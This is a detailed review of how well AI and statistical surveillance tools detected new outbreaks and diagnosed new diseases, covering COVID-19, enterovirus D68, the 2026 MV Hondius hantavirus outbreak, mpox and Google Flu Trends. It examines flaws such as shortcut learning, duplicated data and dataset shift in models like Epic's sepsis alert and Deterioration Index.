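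But the earliest of the 33 clusters was on 17 March, more than two weeks after the city confirmed its first case on 1 March. That cluster was also doubtful because it mixed coughs with smoke inhalation. Weaker clusters may have appeared earlier without reaching the top 33, but this run is not evidence that MUSES would have given an early warning.

Nobles and colleagues recommend using MUSES alongside existing surveillance. Some sick people never go to an emergency department, and hospitals that describe the same illness in different words may split it between topics. The results also depend partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a random 90% of the records from March and April 2020, 22 of the top 30 clusters reappeared.

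### Looking for patients whom known diseases do not explain

A second system starts from known diseases and looks for patients who do not fit them. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (Aronis, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, ILI Tracker, which uses doctors' full notes instead of the one-line complaint. Software checks each note for 79 findings that experts consider relevant, such as wheezing or a high temperature.

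The researchers trained separate models for influenza, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), human metapneumovirus, parainfluenza and "other". Each model estimates how likely a given set of findings is if the patient has that disease. ILI Tracker combines this with how common the disease currently is:

P(disease | findings) is proportional to P(findings | disease) × current share of patients with the disease

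Suppose a patient's findings are ten times as likely with flu as without it. The patient's probability of having flu is 34% if 5% of emergency patients currently have it, and 71% if 20% do.

Adding up the probabilities for all of a day's patients gives the expected number with flu, E. For N patients, the share used the next day is:

new share = (E + m × starting share) / (N + m)

The researchers set m to 10, which has the same effect as adding ten imaginary patients with the diseases in their starting proportions. This prevents large swings on days with few patients but makes little difference in the study, which had roughly 700 patients a day.

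The same calculation shows how well the five models explain each patient. For one patient, the probability of the findings is the sum of P(findings | disease) × current share over all five. Combining these values for everyone seen that day gives a likelihood for the day, which should fall if many patients fit none of the models. ILI Tracker compares it with the likelihoods of up to 60 previous days:

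empirical p-value = share of those previous days with a lower likelihood

A day counts as unusual if this value is 0.01 or less. With 60 days to compare, the smallest value above zero is 1/60, or about 0.017, so only a value of zero triggers an alert. This happens when the day's patients are harder to explain than those on every one of the previous 60 days. If days varied at random, it would still happen about six times a year, so a single alert is weak evidence of an outbreak. Several in one week would be much harder to attribute to chance.

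### The alert of 25 August 2014

Aronis and colleagues applied the system to records from June 2014 to May 2015 from five hospitals in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The system flagged 25 August 2014 as unusual. Eight of the ten patients whose records fit the models worst had signs of a respiratory illness. The system flagged four more days in the week beginning 2 September.

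By 9 September, the data were sufficient to describe the illness. Cough, congestion, wheezing and shortness of breath were unusually common, but fever was not. This pattern matches enterovirus D68, a known virus that none of the four viral models covered. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified an enterovirus D68 outbreak that August and autumn, especially among children.

The researchers made this match afterwards, from the timing and symptoms. It is persuasive, but staff at the city's children's hospital also saw a sudden rise in severely ill children in late August and early September, and the study does not establish whether ILI Tracker would have raised the alarm before they did. The system might be more useful for its list of the least typical patients, which a laboratory could use to choose whose samples to sequence.

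For comparison, the researchers built a simpler autoregressive system that predicts each finding's count from its counts over the previous seven days. ILI Tracker detected the outbreak 14 days earlier than this system did. Those 14 days may be counted from a single alert on 25 August. If so, the lead is about six days when it is measured from 2 September, when the alerts began to cluster.

In a further test, the team copied 2,787 respiratory visits from September 2014 into March 2015 to simulate an outbreak. ILI Tracker raised an alert by the second day, after 152 of these visits. This is encouraging because other respiratory viruses were circulating in March, and the system raised no alert without the added visits. But the added visits made up roughly a tenth of all visits over the two days, so the simulated outbreak was large. They also came from the same period as the real outbreak, so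 the test provides little evidence about how well the system would detect a different disease.

Even a system designed to find unknown diseases can misclassify them as known ones. ILI Tracker's estimates of RSV differed markedly from laboratory counts before January, possibly because some patients with the unmodelled virus looked most like RSV patients. Another alert, on 24 November, also involved mostly respiratory patients, but its cause is still unknown. An isolated alert in May may have occurred by chance.

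All of this evidence comes from one county in one year, with one real outbreak. A new disease would also be harder to distinguish from an ordinary infection if its unusual sign were not on the list of 79 findings.

### Reading the news for outbreaks

Event-based surveillance scans news, official notices and other public reports for signs of outbreaks. BlueDot, a Canadian company, and HealthMap, from Boston Children's Hospital, use software to search reports in many languages. EPIWATCH, developed at the University of New South Wales, does the same in 50 languages. EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) is the WHO's platform for collecting such reports. ProMED relies more on specialists, who select reports, add comments and send them to subscribers.

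The software's main task is to find the few relevant items. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) describes language models that sort articles and social media posts by relevance to an outbreak. Human analysts still have to check what remains. According to WHO, one of its intelligence teams screened 224,000 pieces of information in 2025 and identified 116 major public health events, about one for every 1,900 items. Seventy of these events needed an immediate response.

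These systems rely on someone having already made a report. A few projects have tried instead to use signs of illness that patients leave online, but early attempts such as Google Flu Trends, which used web searches, did not work as well as expected.

### Who noticed the pneumonia cases in Wuhan?

People often cite COVID-19 as proof that AI can discover an outbreak. By late December 2019, however, doctors in Wuhan had already noticed patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about the cases, which soon leaked online. Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist whose December warning Meckawy and colleagues mention, alerted fellow doctors in a private chat the same day. The best-known surveillance alerts came next:

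| Date | System | What the alert reported | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December | HealthMap | Unidentified pneumonia cases in Wuhan | An online news report |
| 30 December | ProMED | Undiagnosed pneumonia in Hubei, with a request for more information | The leaked notice and Chinese media |
| 31 December | BlueDot | A cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan, sent to its clients | Chinese-language news |
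| 31 December | EIOS | The same cluster | ProMED's report |

(The first two dates are in US time. It was already 31 December in China.)

WHO staff had picked up reports of the outbreak by 31 December. Press accounts that credit BlueDot with beating the WHO by more than a week date the WHO's response from a public statement it made in January. BlueDot's more distinctive contribution was to use airline data to estimate which cities the disease might reach next.

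In the Wuhan outbreak, all four systems spread and translated a warning that clinicians and local officials had already given. Their alerts depended on a doctor raising a concern first. ILI Tracker also needs doctors' notes, but it can raise an alert even if none of those doctors suspects an outbreak.

Repeating a warning quickly is still valuable, especially if a government is slow to share it. But a fast alert does not show how serious the threat is. In the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), a record of an expert workshop, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch recalls a January 2020 news report that flu was a bigger problem than the new coronavirus. This was true at the time but badly out of date within weeks.

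Lipsitch also argues that detection systems do not need a representative picture of the population and can concentrate on high-risk places. News-based systems cannot easily do this, because they have the most material from places with active media and good internet access, which are not necessarily where a new disease is most likely to appear.

### The outbreak on the MV Hondius

A hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026 provided a more recent test. The cause was Andes virus, a known South American virus that people usually catch from rodents but that can also spread between people. The outbreak therefore tested whether anyone would notice a rare disease in an unexpected place, rather than a completely new one. WHO (2026) gave these dates in its first public notice, on 4 May:

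| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April | The ship leaves Ushuaia, Argentina |
| 6 April | A passenger develops fever, headache and mild diarrhoea |
| 11 April | He dies on board, and nobody tests him for an infection |
| 24 April | A close contact of his goes ashore ill at Saint Helena, and another man sees the ship's doctor with signs of pneumonia |
| 26 April | The close contact dies in Johannesburg |
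| 27 April | The man with pneumonia leaves for hospital in South Africa |
| 2 May | A fourth patient dies, a laboratory confirms hantavirus in the man with pneumonia, and the UK notifies the WHO |

The WHO learned of the outbreak 21 days after the first death. *Global approaches to infectious disease surveillance and modeling* (2026) describes a widely adopted target of detecting an outbreak within seven days and notifying authorities within one day of detection. Counted from the first symptoms, the seven-day deadline would have been 13 April. Most of the delay was in recognising the outbreak, since the notification came on the same day as the positive test.

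There is no public evidence that BlueDot, HealthMap, ProMED, EPIWATCH, EIOS or any other automated system warned about the ship before 2 May. There were probably very few public reports for them to search. *Cruise ship* (2026), a thread on the disease-tracking forum FluTrackers, reproduces a statement from the ship's operator that there was no evidence of contagion when the first passenger died. The captain told those on board on 12 April. A system that searches public reports cannot find a cluster that nobody has reported, and one death among fewer than 200 people would not stand out in a count of symptoms either.

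The strongest claim for an earlier signal concerns the EPIWATCH platform. *Hantavirus aboard MV Hondius* (2026), an editorial in a University of New South Wales journal, reports that hantavirus had been among the platform's leading outbreak signals in Argentina over the previous two years. It argues that the ship's medical staff might have considered the disease if they had known it was rising there.

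A warning about Argentina could plausibly have helped, since doctors eventually thought of hantavirus partly because of where the first patients had travelled. But it would have applied to every traveller who had been there, and hantavirus is rare. The WHO counted 229 cases across eight countries in the Americas during most of 2025. Fever, headache and mild diarrhoea in a traveller would nearly always have another cause, so the warning would have been much more useful after the first death than before it.

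Other software came too late to help detect the outbreak. Infection Control Today's *The MV Hondius* (2026) praises a dashboard that two epidemiologists built in two and a half hours from news reports, official briefings and other public sources. They announced it on 8 May, six days after the WHO was notified. It may have helped hospitals follow the outbreak, but it produced no new data.

Laboratory testing showed the limits described in the previous section. An extensive panel of tests for respiratory pathogens found nothing in the man with pneumonia. A PCR test specifically for hantavirus then detected it. Metagenomic sequencing was still under way on 4 May. Gavi's *Death on the high seas* (2026) describes later genetic work that traced how the outbreak unfolded.

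The delay could have had worse consequences. According to the operator, 29 guests disembarked at Saint Helena on 24 April, before anyone knew about the virus, and health workers eventually followed contacts in 33 countries and territories. In its final report on 2 July, WHO (2026) counted 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had travelled on the ship, and judged the outbreak contained.

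A simple reporting rule might have saved more time than better software. The editorial suggests that ships should have to report any cluster of two or more severe respiratory illnesses or unexplained deaths, regardless of the share of passengers who are ill. The *Hondius* would have met that condition by 26 April at the latest, six days before the WHO heard about the outbreak. Requiring a test after any unexplained death from respiratory failure could have revealed the virus about two weeks earlier still, if the ship could get a sample to a laboratory able to detect it.

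## Why did so few of the AI tools built for COVID-19 reach reliable use?

Once hospitals had confirmed enough cases of COVID-19, developers could treat it as a known disease rather than flag it as an anomaly. They trained ordinary classifiers on X-rays, CT scans and blood tests from infected patients. Researchers published hundreds of these models in 2020, often reporting near-perfect results, but very few were fit to use on patients.

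### What two large reviews found

The broader review is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) published in the *BMJ* and updated until 2022. They screened 126,978 titles for the final version and included 412 studies, which described 731 new models or tests of existing ones. Of these, 125 were for diagnosing COVID-19, including 75 that used medical images. Most of the other 606 predicted which patients would become seriously ill or die.

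The final version rates only those 606. It puts 545 at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design or analysis probably made the results look better than they would be in practice. It rates 32 as unclear and 29 as low risk. The most common flaw was too little data: models were developed on a median of 414 patients. Even 29 is a generous count, because 22 of them were tests of existing models, all from one British study of 411 patients.

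In a spring 2020 version of their review, Wynants and colleagues rated all 47 diagnostic models they found at high or unclear risk of bias. They later stopped appraising diagnostic models because laboratory tests became widely available after the summer of 2020.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed only models that used chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020 and judged 415 relevant from their titles and abstracts. After reading these in full, they kept 319, of which 61 described their methods well enough to assess in detail. (The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 has 62, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.) They concluded that none of the models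 was of potential clinical use.

In 47 of the 61 papers, researchers tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data, so the results gave no evidence that it would work in another hospital. Thirteen papers reported a test on outside data, but in one of them that data contained the images used for training.

Roberts and colleagues excluded 258 papers from their review for poor documentation, including some from leading journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell*. They note that this was no judgement on the algorithms themselves, so the review does not prove that every model was useless. But a hospital could hardly rely on a model whose developers had not explained how they built it. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* gave a slightly more favourable assessment, rating 12 of 463 papers as mature.

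### X-rays from two different sources

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated why the reported results were so good. They trained networks the same way several published models had been trained. The COVID-19 images were 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, and the controls came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital.

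When the images for each diagnosis come from a different collection, any consistent difference between the two collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A network can then learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease. This shortcut is very hard to remove because the standard methods try to make a model ignore an image's source, and here each source corresponds to one diagnosis.

The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. If performance is measured from the chance level, that is like an AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.74.

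The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. It is therefore not fully explained by journals' tendency to print X-rays that show obvious disease, whereas some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and a normal-looking X-ray. Simpler models had the same problem.

The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

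To check that these features mattered, the team edited the images. Swapping the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the COVID-negative image by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log-odds), enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%. Moving the shoulders in another COVID-negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, multiplied the odds by about 700, enough to turn 0.1% into 42%. These are single examples, but swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much less effect.

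Using images from one region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays alone, and these networks did badly on images from the first two collections. The Spanish controls came from one hospital and the COVID-19 cases from several, at different times, so the networks could still use differences between the sources to tell the two groups apart.

Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, the network could use sex to improve its score at both without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

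### Children, duplicates and circular labels

Age was an even simpler shortcut. Sixteen of the 61 papers in Roberts and colleagues' review used a public set of pneumonia X-rays as controls, often without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a program that labelled every adult "COVID-19" and every child "other pneumonia" would have been right every time.

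The review also describes an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and almost 1, and could distinguish COVID-19 images from others with an AUROC of 0.68.

Duplicated images were another problem. Anyone could upload X-rays to many of the public collections, and developers often merged several collections and released the result under a new name. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". One combined two collections without its creators realising that the first already contained the second, so the same X-ray could appear in both the training and the test data.

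Suppose 30 of 100 test images also appear in the training data. If a model gets 29 of these right but only 49 of the 70 new ones, its measured accuracy is 78%, although its accuracy on new images is only 70%.

Labels in some studies were also circular, because people decided who had COVID-19 by looking at the same images that the model would later analyse. Suppose 100 patients are infected, and a radiologist sees signs of the disease on 60 of their X-rays. If only those 60 count as positive, a model that flags 57 of them has a sensitivity of 95%. Across all 100 infected patients, its sensitivity may be as low as 57%.

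*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* shows how much radiologists' labels can miss. The test data included 38 X-rays that hospital radiologists had reported as normal, although the patients had positive PCR tests. Seven radiologists reread them for the study, and none recognised more than two as COVID-19, while the model flagged 17. The model may have found signs too subtle for people to see, or it may have used a shortcut. Its AUROC fell from 0.925 on data from its own hospitals to 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside datasets.

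### Better tests gave lower scores

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) avoided several of these mistakes. Most of their training X-rays, with and without COVID-19, came from the same group of hospitals in Minnesota. They removed everything outside the lungs before classification, and they rejected about 10% of images as too unusual to classify, which is a practical use of outlier detection. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence*, they report how the model did in increasingly realistic tests:

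| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Above 0.95 |
| The Minnesota hospitals, July 2020 | 0.80 |
| Hospitals in Indiana | 0.76 |
| Emory University hospitals, Georgia | 0.72 |
| Live in 12 Minnesota hospitals, 2020–21 | 0.70 |

The researchers call their first result unrealistic. In that test, the COVID-19 images and the controls came from different collections, as in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment. Removing everything outside the lungs evidently left some differences between the collections.

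The live test was also harder because it excluded patients already known to have COVID-19. Hospitals least need predictions for those patients, so 0.70 is probably the most useful figure in the table. That figure stayed roughly the same over 19 weeks.

A better dataset might not have improved the model's performance much, because many infected people have little or nothing visible on an X-ray. The model did worse on mild cases than on severe ones. *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that radiologists were similarly limited, with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.68 for an algorithm.

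A tool in Singapore had an easier task because it looked for pneumonia of any kind in people with suspected COVID-19 and did not have to tell COVID-19 from other infections. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Deployed at a National COVID-19 Screening Facility* describes how the developers adapted the model using more than 4,000 X-rays from their own institution, then added it to the daily workflow, where it moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on live data. Two senior radiologists had supplied the labels, which is reasonable for pneumonia because doctors normally diagnose it partly from the image.

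### Blood tests in Oxford

The CURIAL models, from the University of Oxford, have some of the best evidence of any diagnostic tool for COVID-19. They use measurements that emergency departments already collect. CURIAL-Lab combines vital signs, such as breathing rate, with several routine blood tests. CURIAL-Rapide needs only vital signs and a blood count, which a machine near the patient can provide in about ten minutes.

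The models described in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) learned from 701 patients with positive PCR tests and 114,957 emergency visits from before the pandemic, all at the same Oxford hospitals. In many X-ray studies, the positive and negative cases came from different sources, which spoiled the results. The Oxford data avoided that problem, but the two groups still came from different periods. The models could have learned to recognize a change in laboratory equipment between 2019 and 2020, for instance, instead of the disease.

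The evaluations dealt with that risk because every patient, infected or not, had a PCR test for the virus. They covered 72,223 patients at four groups of English hospitals, and the researchers included all adult emergency patients who had the necessary tests and had not opted out of research. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.88 at every group, which is well below what many X-ray studies reported but much more believable.

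The models' thresholds transferred less well. Soltan and colleagues set CURIAL-Rapide's threshold to catch 90% of cases, but it caught 83.5% in Portsmouth and 74.3% in Bedfordshire. They suggest that differences in the hospitals' PCR methods may partly explain the shortfall. A hospital adopting the tool would need to check the threshold on its own patients.

At the time, hospitals had to choose between slow PCR tests and rapid lateral flow tests, which missed many infections. Among 3,207 patients admitted in Oxford, 355 had COVID-19. Lateral flow tests alone caught 56.9% of them. Treating a patient as a suspected case if either the lateral flow test or the AI model CURIAL-Rapide was positive caught 88.2%.

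Finding the extra 111 cases would have meant more false positives. CURIAL-Rapide had a specificity of 80.0%, so it would have flagged about 570 uninfected patients, compared with about six for the lateral flow tests. Under the researchers' plan, those patients would have waited in an area with extra precautions until their PCR results arrived. That seems acceptable for a few hours in a pandemic, if the hospital has the space.

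Soltan and colleagues then ran CURIAL-Rapide live in an Oxford emergency department from February to May 2021. Results were ready a median of 45 minutes after a patient arrived, compared with 61 minutes for lateral flow tests and more than seven and a half hours for PCR. However, only ten of the 436 patients tested by PCR were positive. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% corresponds to detecting seven of eight positive patients, apparently because the researchers excluded two with unclear results. The true sensitivity could plausibly be from 53% to 98%.

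The first doctor to see each patient did about as well, with a sensitivity of 75% (six of eight) and almost the same specificity. The model might still have helped, since it correctly ruled out COVID-19 in 31 of the 53 uninfected patients whom doctors had sent to the area for suspected cases. But the researchers hid its predictions from the doctors, so the pilot could not show whether using them would improve care.

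### The tools arrived after the tests

A diagnostic classifier for a new disease is most useful when laboratory tests are scarce, but that is also when it has the fewest confirmed cases to learn from. CURIAL's training cases ran to the end of June 2020, and its live pilot began eight months later. By then the hospital had both PCR and lateral flow tests, and infections were falling. An earlier version of CURIAL had come out in 2020, but even that version needed patients with positive PCR tests to learn from.

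The better predictive models that Wynants and colleagues singled out, such as QCovid and the ISARIC 4C deterioration model, all estimate how likely a person is to become seriously ill, rather than whether they have COVID-19. Those estimates were still useful once anyone could get a test. For hospital patients, the outcome is also known within days or weeks, which gives researchers a steady supply of reliable labels.

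PCR testing also limited the harm that faulty X-ray models could do. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that clinical use of the models his team studied was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with PCR and hospitals worried about liability. One of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

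### Did research on mpox repeat the mistakes?

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash, began to spread widely outside Africa in 2022. It was not new, but few photographs of it were available for training, so developers were in much the same position as with COVID-19 two years earlier. By February 2023 there were already enough studies for a review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Monkeypox*, which notes how few public training images there were. A month later, Thieme, Zheng and colleagues (2023) published *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection* in *Nature Medicine*.

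Some early methods for detecting mpox seem similar to those used for COVID-19. *MpoxNet* (2024) describes a team that trained a network on photographs collected from Google to tell mpox from chickenpox, with an accuracy of up to 97%. In a second study, which added measles and healthy skin, the accuracy was 89%. A clinic would see many more kinds of rash. Photographs found online may also show unusually clear or severe cases, and pictures of different diseases may come from different kinds of website. Similar differences between sources led to the shortcuts in COVID-19 models.

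Another risk comes from augmentation, a sensible way to enlarge a small training dataset by rotating, cropping or recolouring the original images. If developers do this before dividing the data, altered copies of one photograph can end up in both the training and the test set, much like the duplicates in the pooled X-ray collections. *MpoxNet* reports that one model, MonkeyNet, had an accuracy of 93.2% on the original photographs and 98.9% on an augmented set. Such duplicates could explain some of the difference, but so could the extra training data.

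In *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed their study to prevent this by keeping related images together when dividing the data and testing only on original photographs. Their best system, which combined several networks, had an accuracy of 87.3% and an AUROC of 0.939. They describe these results as deliberately conservative compared with studies that relied heavily on augmentation.

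This is clear progress, but it came four years after the outbreak began. The photographs all came from two versions of one public dataset, so the study does not show how well the system would work on photographs from a new clinic. As with COVID-19, a laboratory can confirm mpox with PCR, using fluid from the rash. An mpox classifier would be most useful where that test is slow or unavailable, so researchers should test it there.

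Some recent writing on COVID-19 repeats the early optimism. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, an October 2025 review, cites AUROCs of up to 0.95 for imaging models and describes the models as reliable support for doctors' decisions. But in Minnesota, a model with an AUROC above 0.95 on public datasets had an AUROC of only 0.70 on the patients for whom doctors would have needed it.

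## What happened to AI systems already in use when the disease changed?

Unlike tools built for COVID-19, some systems were already in use when a new disease arrived, and they kept producing estimates and alerts based on older diseases. Google Flu Trends is an early example, and its record is unusually complete because official flu counts were available for comparison.

### Google Flu Trends in 2009

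Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. Google's engineers took the 50 million most common US searches from 2003 to 2007 and compared their weekly counts with the share of doctors' visits for flu-like illness. They kept the 45 searches that matched best and used them to estimate the current week's share. An estimate was ready about a day after the week ended, while the official national figure took one to two weeks.

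In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. The table compares official counts with Flu Trends' estimates at the time. Each figure is the total, over the weeks of an epidemic, of how many percentage points the share of visits for flu-like illness was above normal.

| Epidemic | Area | Official count | Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | United States | 10.3 | 0.3 |
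| Spring 2009 | New York City | 55.5 | 1.3 |
| Autumn 2009 | United States | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Autumn 2009 | New York City | 26.5 | 24.3 |
| Winter 2012–13 | United States | 27.3 | 73.2 |
| Winter 2012–13 | New York City | 26.3 | 77.9 |

Flu Trends almost completely missed the spring wave, which was New York's largest flu epidemic of the decade. The city's count of emergency visits showed the wave clearly and was available just as quickly. That count may have overstated infections, since worried people with mild symptoms were more likely to seek care, but this could hardly explain a fortyfold gap between the two.

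Much of the problem came from the choice of search terms. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that 48% of the original model's search volume was for complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and only 8% was for flu symptoms. Searches for complications had followed flu closely in earlier seasons. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the earlier pattern implied, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track doctors' visits.

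The outbreak also came in spring, whereas all the flu in the training data had come in the normal season, and people may search differently when they fall ill in spring. Bronchitis and pneumonia are more common in winter for reasons other than flu, so the original model may have partly learned to recognise winter, much as an X-ray model can learn to recognise a hospital. Searches for "swine flu" rose, but Google had left such terms out of the model because they had no relationship with flu in previous years.

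Google released a revised model in September 2009, trained partly on data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 search queries, and 69% of their volume concerned flu symptoms. It tracked the autumn wave well nationally, but its estimates for New York peaked three weeks early. Even on the spring data used to train it, the model captured only 28% of New York's spring wave.

Three years later, the revised model made the opposite error and overestimated the 2012–13 season by a factor of two to three. Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu, but they could not check because Google had not disclosed the search terms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance.

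Google's researchers and Olson's team disagreed about how serious the failure was. Cook and colleagues, at Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, concluded that both models performed well during the pandemic as a whole, largely because the estimates correlated with official counts. But correlation does not measure whether estimates are the right size. Suppose visits for flu-like illness are 1, 4, 8 and 3 percentage points above normal in four successive weeks, and a model estimates 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.15. The correlation is perfect, but the model has missed 95% of the excess illness.

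This is close to what happened in New York, where the original estimates rose by only about 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the official figure. Even the correlation for the spring wave depends on which weeks are included. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media attention and obtained 0.29, while Olson and colleagues included them and obtained about 0.95 nationally. The first model failed to capture either the start or the size of the epidemic, and a surveillance system has to get both right.

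### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Epic, a company whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients, supplies hospitals with a model that scores patients for their risk of it and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted these alerts as COVID-19 arrived, allowing at most one per patient per day:

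| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the last column. If the missing patients had never set off alerts and nothing else had changed, there would have been 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day, an increase of 43%, must have come from new or sicker patients.

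Nurses at the University of Michigan reported sepsis alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever and fast breathing, which before 2020 made a bacterial infection fairly likely, often meant COVID-19 in April 2020.

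It is less certain whether the alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. COVID-19 can cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive test for the virus at five Massachusetts hospitals. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have identified patients in real danger. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, whose treatment includes antibiotics, which do not work against a virus.

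Switching off an alert can also harm patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where emergency departments used sepsis alerts, though other improvements in care may explain some of this. Any harm at Michigan was probably smaller than that figure suggests, because in an earlier study there, Epic's model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the model, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

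### A severity score that nobody had tested on COVID-19

Epic's Deterioration Index scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of soon needing intensive care or dying. In spring 2020 the University of Michigan expected at least three times as many patients as it had beds and planned a field hospital for the stable ones. It adopted the index two weeks before the planned opening, although no peer-reviewed study had tested the index, according to Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. That April, Epic promoted the index for COVID-19 in *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), quoting a doctor who said it was "helping save lives". By then, dozens of hospitals were using it on COVID-19 patients, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020).

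Michigan's researchers then tested the index on 392 hospital stays for COVID-19 and published the results in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (2021). The AUROC was 0.79. At a high-risk threshold of 68.8, the index flagged about 55 patients, of whom about 40 deteriorated, but it missed roughly 60 others who deteriorated. A low threshold meant to find patients who could safely move to the field hospital had a negative predictive value of 90%, so one in ten of the patients it cleared would still have deteriorated. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee on such tools, told Reuters that this was not good enough to base a decision on. The hospital never had to make that decision because the surge did not grow large enough.

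At one Michigan hospital, the index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as other patients. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports an AUROC of 0.80 in 607 COVID-19 stays there, and Patel and colleagues list the same figure for the hospital's other patients. A score of how ill someone is may carry over to a new disease better than a diagnosis does, because failing lungs affect breathing and oxygen levels whatever the cause. But in a separate group of 500 COVID-19 patients, the AUROC was only 0.63.

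The meaning of a high score also changed. In Michigan, 20.6% of COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of other patients. The figures for the 68.8 threshold imply a specificity of about 95%. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for other patients, only about one alert in four would correctly predict deterioration, compared with three in four in the COVID-19 study. A hospital that chose its threshold during the pandemic would need to choose again afterwards.

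An AUROC can also overstate how well a tool performs in practice. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5 million scores from 13,737 patients, an average of over 360 per patient. Performance was acceptable when each score counted separately but poor when each hospital stay counted once. When each score counts separately, a stable patient contributes hundreds of easy, correct predictions, but a nurse mainly needs to know whether a patient will get worse.

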